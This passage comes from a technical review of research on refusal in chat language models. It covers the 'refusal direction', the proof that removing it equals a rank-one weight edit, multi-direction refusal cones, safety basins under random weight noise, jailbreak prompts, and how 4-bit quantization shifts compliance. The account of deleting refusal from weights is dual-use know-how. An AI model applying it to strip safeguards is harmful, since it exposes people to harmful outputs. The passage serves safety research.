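| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's request. Llama 2's default system prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, and with it in place the edited Llama 2 models still gave few harmful answers. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since the same prompt had little effect on edited Qwen models. Llama 2 apparently has a way of refusing that still works without the direction, at least when the prompt includes instructions to be cautious. An estimate of target size based on the one direction misses whatever weights support this other way of refusing.

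The models lost little of their ordinary ability. On five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. The largest drop was Qwen 7B's, from 48.1% to 41.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Every model also did worse on a sixth test, TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. That test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, so some of its questions are close to topics these models refuse to discuss.

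Llama 2 7B's score did not fall by as much as 1 point on any of the five ordinary tests. Scores fell by about 7 points when Wei and colleagues deleted individual weights, but the two groups used different tests.

The direction may be harder to find in some newer models. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama 3.1 8B it was about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts and 0.03 for benign ones. Squaring the cosine shows that the direction accounts for only about 12% of an activation's squared length, even for harmful prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues' measure could easily miss a direction like this. In Qwen3 8B, cosines for questions about weapons and hacking clustered near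 zero, but the model had refused only 67 of the questions in that comparison, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

### Why removal equals a rank-one change in each matrix

Arditi and colleagues prove that a single change to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the refusal direction from the activations while the model runs.

A weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns an input t into Wt and adds it to the stream, which changes from x to x + Wt. Removing the direction from the result gives

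(x + Wt) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r̂r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

If x already has nothing along r̂, the first bracket is just x. One would get the same result by leaving the activations alone and replacing W with

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

The condition on x holds throughout the network as long as the same change applies to everything that writes to the stream, including the matrix that turns words into activations.

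The subtracted term is a column vector, r̂, times a row vector, r̂ᵀW, so the change to each matrix has rank one. Entry j of the row vector measures how strongly the j-th input contributes to the output along r̂. The edit removes that contribution and leaves the output in every perpendicular direction unchanged. Wei and colleagues, using a different method, similarly found that a change of rank six or less was enough to remove most refusals in Llama 2 7B.

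### How much noise would match the edit

If a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns writes equally strongly in all 4,096 output directions, each direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the matrix's squared length. The edit deletes one direction, so the length of the edit is √(1/4,096), or 1/64, of the length of the matrix, which is about 1.6%.

The edit is one direction in a space of about 16.8 million dimensions, so by the √(d/n) rule, random noise in the same matrix typically has 1/4,096 of its length along it. For that part to be as long as the edit, the noise would need a length L such that

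L / 4,096 = (length of the weights) / 64

so L is 64 times the length of the weights themselves. Noise that strong would leave nothing of the original matrix. Noise of the same size as the edit, 1.6%, would typically achieve 1/4,096 of it. Half of all draws would also push the other way and slightly strengthen what the matrix writes along the refusal direction.

The result depends little on the assumption that the matrix writes equally strongly in every direction. If r̂ held only 1% of the average direction's share of squared length, the edit would be ten times shorter, but the noise would still have to be 6.4 times as long as the weights. If the matrix wrote more strongly along r̂ than average, the noise would have to be longer than in the even case.

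So when moderate noise breaks refusal, it must do so in some way other than approximating this edit. For instance, it might disturb the earlier layers that recognize a harmful request or the later layers that respond to the refusal direction.

The calculation covers one linear matrix, but a real model has dozens with nonlinear steps in between, and errors from one layer can grow or cancel in the next. If refusal is already close to its threshold, noise can also make the model comply without erasing everything along r̂. The calculation therefore cannot predict how much noise would stop a model from refusing, and researchers have to measure it.

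### Several directions that each control refusal

A difference of means gives only one direction for each layer and position, so Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether other directions work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched more widely in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing these directions was about as effective as removing the difference of means, and lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured on that benchmark probably came from an imprecise direction.

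Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for several perpendicular directions for which any mixture in non-negative amounts also controls refusal. The set of all such mixtures is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as they added dimensions. Larger models supported more dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four brought no gain.

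Two perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. When the team removed one, later layers also contained less of the other, because the nonlinear steps between layers mix them. The team then searched for directions that can be removed without changing how strongly the others are present at any layer. They found several, each less effective than the last. Removing more of them together steadily raised attack success in Gemma 2 2B, and removing four raised it more than removing the difference-of-means direction did.

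All this makes the target larger, but how much larger depends on how the directions combine. If refusal needs every one of them, damaging any one is enough to disrupt it, and the target is about five directions wide. In the worm cell, likewise, a mutation in any of five genes could change the cell's fate. If the directions back one another up, removing one should do little. The cones look more like the first case, while the stricter search, in which the effects add up, suggests partial backup.

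For random noise, the difference is slight. In the 4,096 by 4,096 example, the noise's component along five such edits is √5 times as long as its component along one, so the noise would need to be about 29 times as long as the weights instead of 64.

The count of five is uncertain because every search used the same set of sample replies as its target, and Wollschläger and colleagues had generated those replies with the difference-of-means direction. They could easily have missed a kind of refusal that this direction does not affect.

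### Recognizing harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" after its effect on the model, and acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting markers later.

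Harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of accepted harmful requests were closer to those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they were closer to those of other accepted requests. The model thus seems to represent harmfulness first and refusal a few markers later. According to Zhao, Huang and colleagues' conference slides, the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

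Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. After each request, the team asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The team concludes that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm.

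That conclusion is too strong, because "No" is also a word used in refusals. A commenter on the team's LessWrong post similarly objected that a model answering "No" has not declined to answer. The team replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. In an example from the slides, adding the refusal direction for a harmful request changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". If the direction promotes "No" whatever the right answer is, we can infer little about the model's judgment from a "No". The test still shows that the two directions do different things.

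If refusal depends on recognizing harm first, damage to either stage can prevent refusal, so the target includes the weights behind both. The refusal stage looks narrower. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that refusal directions vary less across kinds of risk than harmfulness directions do.

Attacks also usually seem to affect this stage. Fine-tuning that reversed a model's refusals left its internal signal of harm largely unchanged, and some attacks through the prompt suppressed refusal in the same way. Arditi and colleagues had seen one such case in Qwen 1.8B, where an adversarial suffix lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) proposes coupling the two directions as a defense against attacks through the prompt, but not against changes to the weights.

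### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as a missing attachment or a question about the model's childhood. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and crime, while others cover incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person. The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

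In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Typical pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and the direction for incomplete questions was almost perpendicular to the one for harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Directions from repeated samples of a single category had an average similarity above 0.95, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise.

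Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. At high strength, each made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of all requests, harmful or not. A strong enough push could hide differences between the directions, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. At twice the strength of the crime direction, the humanizing direction made the model refuse 100% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the crime direction. Both made it refuse 66% of harmless requests. The cosine between these two directions is 0.41. If only the component along the crime direction affected refusal, the humanizing direction would need about 2.4 times the strength to have the same effect, which roughly matches the observed factor of two. Gemma's reasons for refusing did differ, as it cited its own limitations with the humanizing direction and mostly cited harm with the crime direction.

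Removing the directions gave less clear results. In Gemma, removing the crime direction stopped 14% of refusals across all categories, and removing any of the other ten stopped at most 4%. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction built from all eleven categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models. Their detailed results suggest that these figures overstate the effect, because they match the best results from other ways of choosing the prompts. Directions built from an even mixture of the categories stopped an average of 35% to 46% over five draws.

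They take the poor results for single categories as a sign that different refusals use different components. But in Gemma, most directions computed from safety prompts barely reduced refusals of safety prompts either, so poor transfer between categories can't be the main explanation. How much removing a direction reduces refusals seems to depend heavily on which prompts were used to compute it.

A separate test is better evidence for extra components. After Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction from Gemma, the model still refused 34% to 45% of the humanizing, incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests it had refused before, but at most 15% of the requests in any safety category.

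The number of directions therefore depends on what counts as refusal. One direction accounts for most refusals on grounds of harm, and a broader definition adds others. These directions overlap a good deal, so the total probably grows much more slowly than the number of reasons to refuse. Joad and colleagues also broke Gemma's activations into 16,384 simpler features and listed the 1,000 most associated with each category of refusal. About 880 features were on all eleven lists in each of the three layers they examined. Some of this overlap may come from the method, because they compared ten of the eleven categories with the same pool of harmless prompts.

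### Why one direction can involve billions of weights

Every matrix that writes to the residual stream contributes to how far the activations lie along the refusal direction r̂. In Llama 2 7B, these matrices hold about 2.1 billion weights, nearly a third of the model. Removing this direction from the matrices changes practically all of those weights, though the 4,096 coordinates of r̂ are enough to determine the whole change.

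Refusal also depends on weights outside these matrices. Some help the model recognize that a request is harmful, which determines the input to the writing matrices. Others, in later layers, respond to the refusal direction and produce the words of a refusal. Damage to either group could stop a refusal even if the matrices that write along r̂ are unchanged.

Weights that serve an unrelated task can interfere with refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, even ones it usually refused in open-ended form. They then disabled the ten attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) that most promote the answer letters. The probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling ten random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The heads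 that pick an answer letter were therefore suppressing refusal, and a change that strengthened similar heads might weaken refusal elsewhere.

The position along r̂ may work in refusal as the signal level does in Yang and Rifkin's threshold account of the worm cell, where many genes can disturb a single quantity. A deliberate change is easy because someone who knows the direction can act on it directly. The harm from a random change depends on how much its many small disturbances, spread over billions of weights, add up or cancel before they reach the threshold.

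## Random directions and the safety basin

Random changes to a chat model's weights barely affect refusal until they are quite large, and then nearly all of them destroy it. Any figure for the share of random changes that harm refusal therefore has to be given for a particular size of change. Most of the evidence comes from chat models released in 2023 and 2024, with only a few random directions tested in each.

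### Moving a model along a random direction

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made the first direct test. For every weight in a model they drew a random number from a Gaussian distribution, which gives a random direction d. They then rescaled d so that its length in each layer equals the length of that layer's weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the weights of layer i, and the double bars mean length. The altered model has weights θ + αd̂, so α is the relative size of the change in every layer. Without the rescaling, the same noise could greatly alter layers with small weights and barely affect layers with large ones.

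The team varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. At each step, each model responded to 80 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, with random sampling turned off. A program searched the replies for stock refusal phrases.

### Where refusal holds and where it fails

In all four models, attack success stayed near its original level in a region around the original weights, then rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call this region the safety basin. Its width and depth varied between models, and it was wider in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B.

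Their sample replies from Llama 2 7B along one direction give an idea of what happens at each size:

| α | Arithmetic question | Request for a tutorial on computer viruses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Complies |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Objects that information is missing | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

Attack success is high at the two ends because the model produces gibberish there, which keyword scoring counts as a successful attack. But the model's text stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, which leaves a range of α where it writes coherent text and complies with harmful requests. Peng and colleagues also scored replies with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and tried a second set of requests based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. The basin had a similar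 shape in both tests, so keyword scoring did not create it.

The weights at −0.25 and 0.25 are equally far from the original, but the model stopped refusing at one and could no longer do the arithmetic at the other. The harm here therefore depended on more than distance. Although this is only one direction and two prompts, it suggests that individual draws still differ near the edge of the basin.

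### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues contrast the step in safety with a gradual decline in utility, which they measured in Llama 2 7B on three multiple-choice tests. They describe utility as highest at the original weights, but the algebra score peaked at α = 0.2, and the US foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than at 0.

The contrast may be largely due to how Peng and colleagues scored the tests. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for safety. They marked each generated answer as right or wrong. They report that Peng and colleagues instead scored utility by the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Those probabilities shift smoothly even while the chosen answer stays the same. When Chen and colleagues also scored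 answers by probability, their curve became smooth.

In some models, safety and utility fail at similar noise sizes when both are measured the same way. Chen and colleagues set noise by the amount per weight. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the safety score did not change with noise up to 0.001, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. In a model whose weights were typically about 0.02, these amounts would be 5% to 30% of a typical weight.

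The safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general ability in the Qwen model and in Llama 3.1 8B, but much narrower in a Mistral model. The prediction that random changes seldom damage refusal before they damage general ability therefore roughly holds in the first two models. In the Mistral model, some random changes would remove refusal and leave general ability intact.

Basin width also depends on model size. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basins were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, basins widened during pre-training. On this evidence, larger and longer-trained models present a smaller target to random noise, though basin width is measured in noise per weight, and typical weights may differ in size between models.

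### What the VISAGE score measures

Peng and colleagues summarize a basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success), for α between −0.5 and 0.5

Each score is an average over three random directions. For Llama 2 7B, using eight directions gave nearly the same result. The scores were 90.4 for Llama 3, 85.3 for Llama 2, 82.0 for Mistral and 77.4 for Vicuna. Llama 3 has no default system prompt, so its score was measured with Llama 2's. On the full AdvBench set of 520 requests, attack success against the unaltered models was between 0.2% and 2.5%, so the score can distinguish models that look almost equally safe by that measure.

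The score is a poor measure of the basin's width, however, because it averages only over points where attack success is below 100%. A model that refused everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond would score 100, and so would one that refused everything up to 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and propose width as a separate measure for future work. Width would be more useful for estimating the size of a target, because it measures how much random change the weights can take before the model stops refusing.

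The score also depends on the prompt. An earlier version of Mistral 7B scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one. The weights are identical, but refusal is much easier to disturb without the prompt. This fits Yang and Rifkin's threshold account of the worm cell, since a prompt that urges caution presumably moves the model further from the point where it would comply.

Peng and colleagues also propose that VISAGE predicts how well refusal will survive fine-tuning, but they have little evidence for this. They compared two models. After training on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna.

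There is better evidence that fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to noise. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on ordinary instructions and measured a VISAGE score of only 21.1. Their method for restoring safety raised it to 56.1. Without added noise, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 24.7% of AdvBench requests, so most of the shortfall seems to come from the noise. A fine-tuned model can apparently refuse most harmful requests but tolerate much less random change to its weights than before.

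### Why the edge is sharp, and how large a target it implies

Springer and colleagues derived a rule in which expected harm grows smoothly with the square of the size of the weight change. Attack success can still jump suddenly when the loss inside the model is smooth. With sampling turned off, a model refuses as long as the opening word of a refusal is more probable than any other word. Increasing noise can shrink that word's margin over the next most probable word for some time before the reply changes. If 80 blunt requests have similar margins, their replies will change at similar noise sizes.

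Experiments on other abilities support this account. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models of up to 32 billion parameters with Gaussian noise and three other kinds of random change. They measured each task's margin in the intact model, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. Tasks with larger margins withstood more damage, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in how early tasks failed. Fragility fell roughly with the square of the margin, as expected if damage grows with the variance of the noise.

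Their tasks did not include refusal. By the same reasoning, though, a model should start complying with borderline requests before plainly harmful ones as noise is added to its weights, so a test made up of plainly harmful requests would overstate how much noise refusal can withstand.

Chen and colleagues argue that margins are only part of the explanation. Inside a basin, noise often changed an answer's wording but left its conclusion correct, so the altered models were not just repeating the same most probable words.

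The basin gives some idea of how many directions refusal depends on. Random noise would have to be 64 times as long as the weights to erase the refusal direction, but noise of 25% to 50% of their length stops Llama 2 7B from refusing. The noise must therefore break refusal in other ways, presumably many.

Erasing the refusal direction changes each matrix by about 1.6%, so random noise has to be 16 to 32 times as long to have a similar effect. Under the √(d/n) rule, a random change must be √(n/d) times as long as a targeted one to move the network equally far within the target. That would put n/d between 16² and 32². As a rough estimate, the target would then take up 0.1% to 0.4% of all directions, or about 7 million to 27 million directions in a 7-billion-parameter model.

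The estimate assumes that all sensitive directions matter equally. The refusal direction probably has an unusually strong effect. If so, there are more sensitive directions than estimated, and most of them matter less. Either way, they make up a small share of the space but are so numerous that different draws of noise should do similar damage.

Chen and colleagues saw nearly identical safety curves along different random directions. They estimate with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score of Qwen 2.5 7B exactly unchanged at a noise level they give as 0.01 per weight. However, the noise levels in their paper are inconsistent. The level at which average safety stays above 0.9 is 0.003 in one part and 0.03 in another.

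A handful of directions could easily miss a rare bad one. If 5% of draws were far worse than the rest, a sample of eight would contain none of them about two times in three. Such rare failures do occur when the random change is a set of flipped bits. *Rotated Robustness* reports that its small model collapsed in 5% of trials. Replaying the flips from typical collapses one at a time revealed single bits that were enough to reproduce the collapse. Gaussian noise doesn't change any one weight as much as those flips did, so its effects probably vary less.

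### When noise appears to make a model safer

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past a model's refusals. Adding slight noise to the weights stopped many of these prompts from working, so the noise appears protective on this test even though it appears neutral on plain requests.

This is probably because attackers search for wording that works on one particular set of weights, so the original weights are close to the best case for the attack and almost any change will weaken it. Wei and colleagues' targeted deletions instead made failed suffixes work. Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise to the weights before each reply as a simple defense, but acknowledge that an attacker could respond by optimizing a prompt against several noisy copies at once. Their evidence from Llama 2 is thin because they had only six prompts, two of which failed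 on the unaltered model.

Noise in the weights can also make a model safer on plain requests when its starting point is poor. Without its system prompt, Vicuna 7B v1.3 was less safe at its original weights than at slightly altered ones. Springer and colleagues' formula rules out such improvements.

For ordinary tasks, such improvements may be common. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that a substantial fraction of random changes to large, well-trained models improve performance on a given task, while almost none do in small models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search on 18 models, which drew 300 random changes per model and kept the 20 that scored best on a set of school mathematics problems. On new problems, an average of 20% of those 20 still beat the original model, or about 4 confirmed improvements per 300 draws, though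 the other 280 changes were not retested.

The gains from random weight changes may not come from better weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this matched or beat random changes to the weights. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers and then selecting or voting among them. A higher score after a random change is therefore weak evidence of a better model, and the same applies when noise seems to improve refusal.

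### Directions chosen for their effect

The basin describes typical directions and is a poor guide to the worst ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging change of a given length and found that every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Because such a change ruins the whole model, it does not match the selective damage that the small-target hypothesis predicts. Moving in the direction of ten training steps on harmful examples came closer to that prediction, quickly destroying safety while leaving mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

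Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the width of the basin. Suppose that noise of standard deviation σ on every weight leaves an average share p of replies safe. After any further change of length L, including a targeted one, the noisy model's share of safe replies is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With p = 0.9, the guarantee falls to one half at L = 1.28σ. The noise itself has a length of about σ√n, or 84,000σ in a model with 7 billion weights. The guarantee therefore covers only targeted changes that are at least 65,000 times shorter than the random ones the model can tolerate. It is this weak because it has to allow for the case in which every failure lies along a single direction, where random noise barely moves the model. Robustness to noise is thus compatible with almost any degree of weakness to a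 deliberate change.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in the weights of Llama 2 7B. The alignment direction runs from the unaligned base model to the aligned chat model, and the harmful direction is the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. The model stayed safe over a wide range along the alignment direction but only a narrow range along the harmful direction, so they describe the basin as narrow. The wide range must have a limit, because moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction leads to the unaligned base model.

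Yang and colleagues also argue that moving at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous, because harmful updates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 with it. This does not follow, because in a space with billions of dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, including the random directions that Peng and colleagues found to be safe. Yang and colleagues' own random directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.008 with the alignment direction. A formula that Peng and colleagues use, √(2/πn), gives a typical value of about 0.00001 for n = 7 billion weights, so it is also unclear how Yang and colleagues drew or compared their directions.

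Their defense penalizes the part of an update that lies outside the alignment direction. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it lowered the share of harmful replies from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the task. It may work because it suppresses many updates, including harmful ones.

### Noise in activations

Weight noise changes a model's behavior by changing its activations. If noise E is added to a weight matrix W, an input x produces Wx + Ex instead of Wx, and the next layer receives this disturbed activation. Adding fresh noise directly to activations tests the same weakness, except that the disturbance then differs each time, even for the same x, instead of staying fixed at Ex.

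Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, suggest one way a model could absorb small disturbances. They moved activations away from their natural values and found that later layers tended to pull them back. In Llama 3 8B, they also found two basins along the refusal direction, one for refusals and one for compliant replies. Pushing the activations into the refusal basin at a single position in the text made the model refuse a harmless request.

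This would explain both the flat region and the sharp edge, since later layers would correct a small disturbance but carry a larger one into the other basin. However, Finlayson and colleagues worked with intact weights, whereas noise in the weights also damages the layers that make these corrections.

However, Shahani and colleagues (2025) found in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* that noise in the activations degrades safety. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) extends the finding to noise in the weights. These results conflict with the safety basin only if the noise was small enough to fall inside it.

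### Evidence from newer models

Tests of Gaussian weight noise have mostly used older models. Wang and Bagci, writing in November 2026, still used models from 2024. Random hardware faults provide some evidence from later ones. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the effects of flipping random bits in three recent models while they worked as agents. The faults made Qwen3.6-27B take harmful actions more often in a test of agent misalignment, but Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B showed no consistent increase. Some faulty models remained fluent and produced valid but wrong actions. Bit flips are closer to point mutations than to noise in every weight, so these results do not show how wide the newer models' basins are.

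Future tests will also have to account for variation not caused by changes to the weights. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts were refused under some combinations and answered under others. Peng and colleagues avoided this variation by turning sampling off, but that also makes a request the model barely refuses look the same as one it refuses firmly. Refusals may therefore start to weaken at noise levels where the basin still looks flat, and repeated sampling at each level could reveal this.

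## Rounding to 4 bits compared with random noise of the same size

Rounding a chat model's weights to 4 bits can raise or lower how often it complies with borderline requests by around 10 percentage points, depending on the model. In the most direct comparison, random weight changes of the same size also moved compliance by several points in both directions, with an average shift close to zero. Rounding therefore seems to act much like one random draw from changes of that size. That would help explain why audits of 4-bit models disagree, since each audit tests different draws.

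### What rounding does to the weights

Developers usually release chat models with 16 bits per weight. People who run them on laptops or phones often use 4-bit copies, which are about a quarter of the size. This compression is called quantization. A common method splits each row of a weight matrix into groups of 64 weights, picks 16 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest weight in each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest value. The rounding does not depend on what any weight does, so any effect on safety behavior is incidental.

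The size of the change depends on the spacing between the 16 values. If the 64 weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the lowest and highest are typically about 4.7s apart, so the 16 values are about 0.31s apart. If the rounding errors are spread evenly up to half a step in either direction, their typical size is the step divided by √12, or about 0.09s, which gives a relative change of about 9%. The measured change is 9.3% to 9.4% in the two models discussed most below. This is about six times the size of the edit that erases the refusal direction, but well inside the safety basin that Peng and colleagues measured with random noise in Llama 2 7B.

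If a 4-bit copy refuses less often than the original, the cause could be the size of the weight change alone or the particular pattern of rounding errors. Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes between these causes. It compares 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with the 16-bit originals on the same prompts, with random sampling turned off.

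The experiment had two settings. In the "forced start", each model received 562 harmful requests, and Kaya started each reply with the first eight tokens (short pieces of text) of a compliant reply generated by a copy of the model without its refusal direction. In the "free start", each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own replies. Another language model judged whether each reply at least partly did what the prompt asked. Positive shifts below mean more compliance than the original model showed.

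### Label churn and the 8-bit null

Before testing 4-bit copies, Kaya measured how often the judge's labels change when the weights are rounded to 8 bits, which should hardly matter. Rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 values per group instead of 16, so the errors are about 17 times smaller, with a relative size of roughly 0.5%. The 8-bit copies gave ordinary text almost exactly the same probability as the originals did.

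Even so, only 8% of forced-start replies from Qwen2.5-3B, 35% from Llama-3.2-3B and 7% from Qwen3-4B matched the original's token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, respectively. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

The share of prompts whose label changes is called churn. At 4 bits it roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. But two runs of the same unrounded model with random sampling disagreed on 15.1% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% in Llama-3.2-3B, so one refusal that disappears after rounding is weak evidence that rounding weakened safety. Churn measures how many decisions a small change can flip, and the shift measures whether those flips go mostly in one direction.

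The same cancellation occurs in reward models, which developers use to score replies for training or selection. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found that 4-bit rounding reversed 1.1% to 12.3% of these models' preferences between two replies, mostly where the original scores were nearly tied. In one model, rounding made 60 correct choices wrong and 59 wrong choices correct, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

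An 8-bit copy is not always a reliable baseline. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. One of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, refused about 10 points more often at 8 bits. Their 8-bit method also rounds activations, which makes the output depend on which prompts the model processes together. Shuffling the order of 520 harmful requests changed 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal labels at 8 bits and one at 16 bits.

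### Two shifts in opposite directions

With a forced start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original. The automated judge labeled 24.2% of the copy's replies harmful, compared with 18.0% of the original's, a shift of +6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies from the three models without knowing which reply came from which copy. By these labels, the shift for Qwen2.5-3B was +19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4).

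The judge probably undercounts harm. Most replies reached the 128-token limit, and the judge tended to pass replies that had begun to comply when they were cut off. The evidence supports the direction of the shift well but not its size, because the figure of 19.4 rests on few observations. Among the 101 pairs that the judge had split, only the 4-bit reply was harmful by the human labels in 34, and only the original's reply in 9. This difference contributes about 4.4 points. Most of the rest must come from 25 pairs that represent the 393 where the judge found no harm in either reply, so each of the 25 counts for about 16 prompts.

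Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate did not shift with a forced start. With a free start, rounding lowered its compliance on the jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%, a shift of −10.3 points (interval −14.0 to −6.2). The model stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13.

After rounding, Llama seems more likely to refuse requests with jailbreak-style wording whether or not they are harmful, which does not mean it is better at recognizing harm. Its refusals of harmless requests written in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance.

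Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting (−1.6 points with a forced start and +3.8 with a free one).

A general loss of ability does not explain these results. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced the likelihood of ordinary replies more than any other working format in each model, yet it changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behavior by only −0.7 points. Standard 4-bit rounding reduced this likelihood least in Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the largest free-start shift.

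### Random changes of the same size

To find out where the shifts came from, Kaya computed the rounding error E, which is the rounded weights minus the original weights W. Adding E to W reproduces the 4-bit model. Other versions of the error give controls:

- The reversed version, W − E, moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction.
- The shuffled versions keep the same errors within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights.
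- The Gaussian versions replace the errors with random noise and match the error's length in every row of every matrix.
- The scaled versions use half or twice the real error.

Kaya built the full set of controls only for the two combinations of model and setting that had shown a shift. Kaya also tested four of the controls (the reversed error, two shuffles and one Gaussian draw) on Qwen3-4B with a forced start, where it had not shifted. All four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

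| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Error shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

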